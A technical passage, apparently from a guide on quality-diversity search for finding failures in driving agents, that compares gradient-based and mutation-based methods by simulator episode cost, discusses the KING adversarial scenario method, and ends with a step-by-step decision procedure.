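Some failures occur because the search has raised the score by exploiting a simulator bug, such as one that lets a pedestrian pass through the parked van or accelerate faster than a person can. The tester can search each recorded episode for overlapping objects, sudden jumps in position and impossible speeds. The tester can also repeat the episodes with a shorter time step. At 0.05 seconds per step, a car at 14 metres per second moves 0.7 metres between updates, enough to turn a near miss into a recorded hit or the reverse. If the collision rate changes sharply at 0.01 seconds, the simulator's settings are causing at least part of the failure. The tester should repeat any remaining failures in a second simulator, if one is available, before a developer changes the victim to fix them.

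## Counting simulator steps and choosing a method

Re-testing and estimating a gradient both use episodes that the search could have used to try new solutions. To compare methods that divide their episodes differently, a tester can count the episodes each one needs per new solution.

### The break-even rule

Suppose one round of a search runs $G$ episodes only to estimate gradients and $B$ episodes to test new solutions. Let $v$ be the average amount that each of those solutions adds to the QD score, and $u$ the average amount that a plain mutation adds at the same point in the run. Plain search would gain $(G+B)\,u$ from the round's episodes, and the gradient method gains $B\,v$. The gradient pays only if

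$$\frac{v}{u} > 1+\frac{G}{B}$$

CMA-MEGA with perturbation estimates runs 100 episodes to estimate gradients and 100 to evaluate branches, so each branch has to improve the archive more than twice as much as a plain mutation to make better use of the simulator.

The walking experiments of Tjanaka and colleagues allow a rough check, because the final QD score is the sum of all the improvements in a run. MAP-Elites and CMA-MEGA each ran a million episodes, but CMA-MEGA tested half as many solutions. Doubling the ratio of CMA-MEGA's final score to that of MAP-Elites therefore gives the average $v/u$, which is 2.3 on Ant, 2.1 on Half-Cheetah, 1.6 on Walker and 1.1 on Hopper. CMA-MEGA needed a ratio above 2 to finish ahead, so it did slightly better than MAP-Elites on Ant and Half-Cheetah and worse on Walker and Hopper. The true ratios are probably a little higher, since luck inflates the MAP-Elites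 scores more.

A tester can measure both quantities during a run by switching between the two kinds of search. Suppose that on the crossing 2,000 mutations add 60 points to the QD score, and ten CMA-MEGA rounds, also 2,000 episodes, add 80 points from 1,000 branches. Then $u$ is 0.03, $v$ is 0.08 and the ratio is 2.7, so CMA-MEGA gains more per episode. Both measurements have to come from the same stretch of the run. Almost any candidate fills an empty cell early on, so comparing early mutations with late branches would make the gradient look less useful than it is.

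A search can lower the threshold by testing more branches per gradient. Finite differences on the twelve scenario parameters take 24 episodes, so with 100 branches the factor is only 1.24. But the branches then crowd into the same neighbourhood, and the average branch adds less. In a deterministic simulator, the search can also offer the perturbed copies to the archive. If each copy adds $w$ on average, the condition becomes

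$$\frac{v}{u} > 1+\frac{G}{B}\Big(1-\frac{w}{u}\Big)$$

If the copies are as good as ordinary mutations, the factor falls to 1. In a noisy simulator, part of $w$ comes from luck and would disappear on re-testing.

### Where the simulator steps go

The table lists the number of episodes per round at the published settings. The last column gives the factor by which each new solution has to outperform a plain mutation, which takes one episode.

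| Method | Episodes per round | New solutions per round | Episodes per new solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| PGA-ME | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| DCRL-ME | 256 | 256 | 1 |
| ASCII-ME | 256 to 8,192 | the same | 1 |
| CMA-MEGA, either variant | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| DCG-ME | 512 | 256 | 2 |
| PPGA | about 10,700 | 300 | about 36 |
| MEMES | 16,384 | 32 | 512 |
| ME-ES | 10,030 | 1 | 10,030 |

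PGA-ME and DCG-ME need no episodes to estimate the gradient. DCG-ME still gets a 2 because Faldor and Flageat also run the greedy actor 256 times per round. Leaving out those runs would understate DCG-ME's simulator use by half.

Each round of PPGA runs 300 branches for ten episodes of 1,000 steps, which makes 3 million steps. For the PPO part, *Imitation from Diverse Behaviors* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which builds on PPGA, lists 3,000 parallel simulators and 128 steps in each per iteration. With those settings, one iteration collects 384,000 steps, and dividing them into eight parts gives the minibatch of 48,000 steps that Batra and colleagues used. Ten iterations for the gradients and ten for the walk add 7.68 million steps, so a round takes about 10.7 million.

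Hedayatian and colleagues give a slightly higher figure of 2.74 billion steps for 200 rounds of PPGA, or 13.7 million per round. The extra 3 million would match one more evaluation of 3,000 full episodes, perhaps of the search policy. Their total also suggests that the copies share the 3,000 simulators, because if each of three copies had 3,000 of its own, the gradients alone would take 11.5 million steps and the whole round more than 18 million.

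### Learning time and graphics processors

Episodes are the right unit only when the simulator is the slow part. Wan and colleagues needed roughly two days on one 48-gigabyte GPU for each of their PPGA-based experiments. If those runs lasted the 2,000 rounds that Yu and colleagues list, the GPU processed about 120,000 steps per second, including learning. At that speed, 100,000 episodes of the crossing would take under three minutes. A driving simulator that renders camera images might need ten seconds per episode, so 100,000 episodes would take 11.6 days on one process, or 17 hours on sixteen.

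The break-even rule also works in time if learning time is converted into the number of episodes that could have run instead. In the comparison by Tjanaka and colleagues, the critic added roughly ten to fifteen hours to a run of a million episodes, or about 0.05 seconds per episode. For a simulator that takes ten seconds per episode, that adds half a percent to the running time. For one that finishes 600 crossing episodes per second, 30 more episodes could run in that time, so each critic-made solution would have to be about 31 times as good as a mutation to break even. Newer hardware trains critics faster, but the difference between the two simulators is too large for that to matter much.

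Published batch sizes reflect the same trade-off. Mitsides and colleagues chose one for each algorithm by rescaling its QD scores and running times from 0 to 1 across the batch sizes they tried, then multiplying the score by the time saved. A batch size that gives the best archive but takes the longest therefore gets a zero. This formula makes sense for someone with a fast GPU simulator, but a tester with a slow simulator would do better to ignore it and use the small batches that gave PGA-ME and DCRL-ME their highest scores.

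MEMES was the only algorithm in that study whose scores generally rose with larger batches, although its running time fell less than the others'. After a million episodes, PPGA and MEMES both had lower QD scores than ASCII-ME on all five walking tasks, but both were designed for far more episodes.

### 100,000 episodes on the crossing

Suppose the tester has a budget of 100,000 episodes, or 20 million steps, for the driving example. Re-running 400 elites 50 times each takes 20,000 episodes, which leaves 80,000 for the search. If the search fills only 150 cells, the re-runs take 7,500 episodes, and the tester can use another 7,500 to replay the same elites against a reference driver to see which failures were avoidable.

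The scenario version, which searches over 12 numbers, divides its 80,000 episodes as follows. The counts exclude the single run of the search point in each CMA-MEGA round.

| Method | Gradient estimates | New scenarios tried |
|---|---|---|
| Line mutation or CMA-ME | 0 | 80,000 |
| CMA-MEGA, 24 finite-difference runs and 100 branches | 645 | 64,500 |
| CMA-MEGA, 24 finite-difference runs and 25 branches | 1,632 | 40,800 |
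| CMA-MEGA, 100 perturbed runs and 100 branches | 400 | 40,000 |
| Evolution strategy, 100 perturbed runs and one new scenario | 792 | 792 |

Plain search tries 200 scenarios per archive cell. On a problem this small, that will probably fill most of the cells that can be filled, leaving the gradient methods to find the rest. Finite differences with 100 branches tests about a fifth fewer candidates than plain search, the smallest reduction among the gradient methods in the table.

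The adversary has 20,994 weights, and many more methods apply.

| Method | New adversaries tried | Learning during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Line mutation | 80,000 | none |
| PGA-ME | 80,000, about 39,000 of them by gradient | 238,500 critic steps |
| DCRL-ME | 80,000, about 20,000 of them by gradient | 310 rounds |
| ASCII-ME | 80,000, half of them by gradient | no critic |
| DCG-ME | 40,000, half of them by gradient | 465,000 critic steps |
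| CMA-MEGA by perturbation | 40,000 | 400 gradient estimates |
| PPGA, reduced | 4,500 | 15 rounds |
| PPGA, published batches | 300 | one round |
| MEMES | about 156 | about five steps per strategy |
| PPO with new seeds | 1 | 16 million steps |

The reduced PPGA uses 500 simulators, five iterations for the gradients and ten for the walk, and runs each of its 300 branches once, so a round takes 5,100 episodes. The four copies share the simulators, which leaves each with 16,000 steps per PPO iteration, and nobody has tested PPGA with so few. The last row assumes 10 million steps per adversary, the length of the runs in the accident study by Qiu and colleagues, so the budget covers only one complete run of this baseline.

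PGA-ME and DCRL-ME look best on these counts. PGA-ME's critic would get about 8% of the training it gets in a full walking run. That may be enough, since on Hopper PGA-ME had reached over 70% of its final QD score after 100,000 episodes, though Hopper is a walking task and the result may not carry over to the tester's simulator. The tester doesn't have to commit all 80,000 episodes at once. A sensible start is 5,000 for the plain run and 15,000 for PGA-ME, since half of PGA-ME's candidates are mutations anyway. The tester can then compare $u$ and $v$ in the log and give the remaining 60,000 episodes to whichever source adds more.

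### Gradients against black-box search in driving

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence that gradients help to find driving failures, in *KING*. They attacked two agents that learned to drive by imitation in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. One agent plans from an overhead map of the road and the other from a camera and a laser scanner. The search changes the steering and acceleration of each surrounding vehicle at every time step, so four vehicles over 80 steps would come to 640 numbers. That is far more than the twelve for the crossing and far fewer than a network has.

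CARLA itself has no derivatives, so KING replaces its physics with a *kinematic bicycle model*, a short formula for where a car goes under given steering and acceleration. It then works in a loop:

1. Run the scenario with the tested agent reacting to the traffic.
2. Compute a cost. The main part is the average distance between the tested car and the nearest attacker, and smaller penalties apply when attackers get too close to one another or leave the road.
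3. Differentiate the cost back through the bicycle model to each attacker's earlier actions.
4. Change the actions a little and repeat until the tested car collides.

An attacker's action affects the distance by moving the attacker and by changing what the tested car sees, and therefore how that car drives. KING uses the derivative of only the first effect, so it never has to differentiate the driving policy or the camera images. Hanselmann and colleagues could compute both derivatives for the map-based agent, but the full gradient gave worse results for the same computing budget because passing derivatives through the policy and the renderer takes so long. They suspect that the second effect will matter more as driving agents get harder to attack.

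KING's success rate at causing collisions was 20% higher than that of black-box optimisation, and it needed less optimisation time. A rule-based expert with full knowledge of the scene picked out the KING scenarios in which a collision was avoidable. Training on the expert's solutions reduced the agent's collisions on both new KING scenarios and hand-written ones.

This result supports using gradients on an adversarial task, but not *estimated* gradients. KING's gradient is an exact derivative of a simplified model and takes no extra episodes, so $G$ is zero. KING also has no archive. Its variety comes from starting in different traffic scenes, and the success rate does not measure how many distinct failures it found.

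A tester could apply this idea to the crossing. Suppose the pedestrian walks straight towards the car's path for three seconds and ends up one metre short of the car. Walking 0.1 metres per second faster would bring him 0.3 metres closer, so the derivative of the distance with respect to his speed is −3, which the tester can compute from one recorded episode. The same method works for the other six numbers in his script. It fails for the car's initial speed, its distance and lane position, the grip and the parked van, because their effects depend on how the car drives. It also gives almost no gradient for the impact speed, because it holds the car's path fixed. An emitter using these gradients could turn near misses into collisions, while mutation varies the impact speed and finds new cells. Nobody seems to have tried this inside an archive.

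Later work on driving and decision-making agents has mostly done without gradients. *DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) divides the scenario parameters into low-dimensional boxes and rates each box by how risky its scenarios have been, how often it has been tested and how its neighbours have done. While the rate of failures found stays above a threshold, the search makes small changes to earlier scenarios that proved sensitive. When the rate drops below the threshold, it jumps to a little-tested region with promising ratings. Across five agents, DiCriTest improved the generation of failing scenarios by 56% on average over existing tools. Neither DiCriTest nor those tools used gradients, so this large gain came just from using past episodes better.

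The traffic study by Huang and colleagues included policy gradient baselines, but these had no archive. No experiment published through 2026 appears to compare a gradient emitter with a plain one on driving scenarios while keeping the archive fixed. For now, testers have to measure the break-even factor on their own systems.

### Searching inside a pretrained policy

The gradient estimates for the adversary are poor because it has so many weights. Bendib and colleagues avoid this problem by searching over the 50-number input $z$ of their pretrained network, a *behavioral foundation model*. Their archive stores values of $z$.

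Their method also improves elites without a critic. During pretraining, the model learns a list of features $\phi(s)$ for each state, arranged so that if a reward is close to $\phi(s)^\top z$, then the policy with input $z$ is close to the best one for that reward. Finding the best input for a new reward is then a linear regression over recorded states:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z\ \mathbb E\Big[\big(r(s)-\phi(s)^\top z\big)^2\Big], \qquad z' = (1-\alpha)\,z+\alpha\,z^*$$

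The second formula moves an elite slightly towards $z^*$. Bendib and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.02 and rescale the result to a fixed length. They create half of the candidates this way and half by mutation. The operator uses only episodes that the search has already run, so $G$ is zero and the learning time is close to zero. The worse the features fit the reward, the less accurate the improvement is. The operator also draws every elite towards one point, much as PGA-ME's critic does. At 2% per step, a lineage would cover half the distance after about 35 steps in a row.

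Their runs lasted 200,000 episodes, only two and a half times the 80,000 on the crossing. The competing methods archived policies with two layers of 128 units, the same as the crossing adversary. Two of them were controls. One started its search from networks trained on the same recordings, and the other compressed the search space with a model learned from its own archive. Both scored near zero on the maze and cube tasks, as DCRL-ME did. So neither pretraining the starting weights nor reducing the number of dimensions during the search was enough.

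Bendib and colleagues also found that the quality of the archive levelled off early in pretraining, well before the model reached its best performance on single tasks, so the approach needs less pretraining than it first appears. The recordings still count against the budget, and collecting 20,000 episodes of random pedestrian movement would use a quarter of the search episodes. Those recordings would also contain the driver's reactions, so the model would probably need retraining for a new driver.

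None of the tasks had an adversary, but success is rare in the maze and cube tasks, as it is when searching for a competent victim's failures.

### A decision procedure

The steps go from the cheapest check to the most expensive commitment.

1. **Run plain search for about 5,000 episodes.** Use line mutation or CMA-ME on scenarios, with an objective that rewards near misses. The football, traffic and fault-diversity studies all support this on adversarial tasks. If nearly every episode scores the same, fix the objective before trying anything else.

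2. **Count the numbers in a solution.** Up to a few dozen, stay with plain search. If the scenarios keep landing in one region of the archive, add branches along finite differences, which so far rest on arithmetic alone. With a few hundred numbers that describe movements, try a gradient through a simple motion model, as in KING, which has adversarial evidence. With thousands of weights, go on to the next step.

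3. **Look at the reward.** If the adversary can earn something at most steps, use a critic, starting with PGA-ME. The preference for a critic over perturbation rests on locomotion alone. If only a final score exists, perturbation remains possible, but for a network it needs thousands of episodes per gradient, and searching over scenario parameters will usually be the better use of them.

4. **Time an episode.** When one takes a second or more, critic training adds little, so use PGA-ME or DCRL-ME with small batches. When a GPU runs thousands of episodes at once, ASCII-ME gives a full archive sooner. PPGA or a repulsive population such as RePPO makes sense only with billions of steps to spend. All of these rankings come from locomotion.

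5. **Check where the gradient candidates land.** If they crowd into a few cells, switch to DCRL-ME, provided the rewards are never negative and every episode ends with a value for each measure. This too rests on locomotion, although the red-teaming study with language models found that a reward tied to the requested type of attack widened coverage. PPGA also needs a step-by-step stand-in for each measure. If a measure is a label that someone assigns after the episode, no method here can follow its gradient, and the search has to rely on the archive or on a bonus for reaching new cells.

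6. **Re-run one elite 20 times.** If its scores vary as much as the scores of neighbouring elites differ, use adaptive sampling and keep more episodes for the corrected archive. A critic is then a better choice than perturbation, judging by the walking robots.

7. **If the search still finds no failures, change what it searches.** A predictor trained on the victim's earlier failures has strong adversarial evidence, but it needs the training record. A pretrained policy needs only recordings of movement, and its evidence comes from mazes and manipulation.

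8. **Apply the break-even rule after about 20,000 episodes.** If gradient candidates add less to the archive per episode than mutations do, give their share to mutation. The rule itself is only arithmetic, and the tester's own log supplies the numbers.
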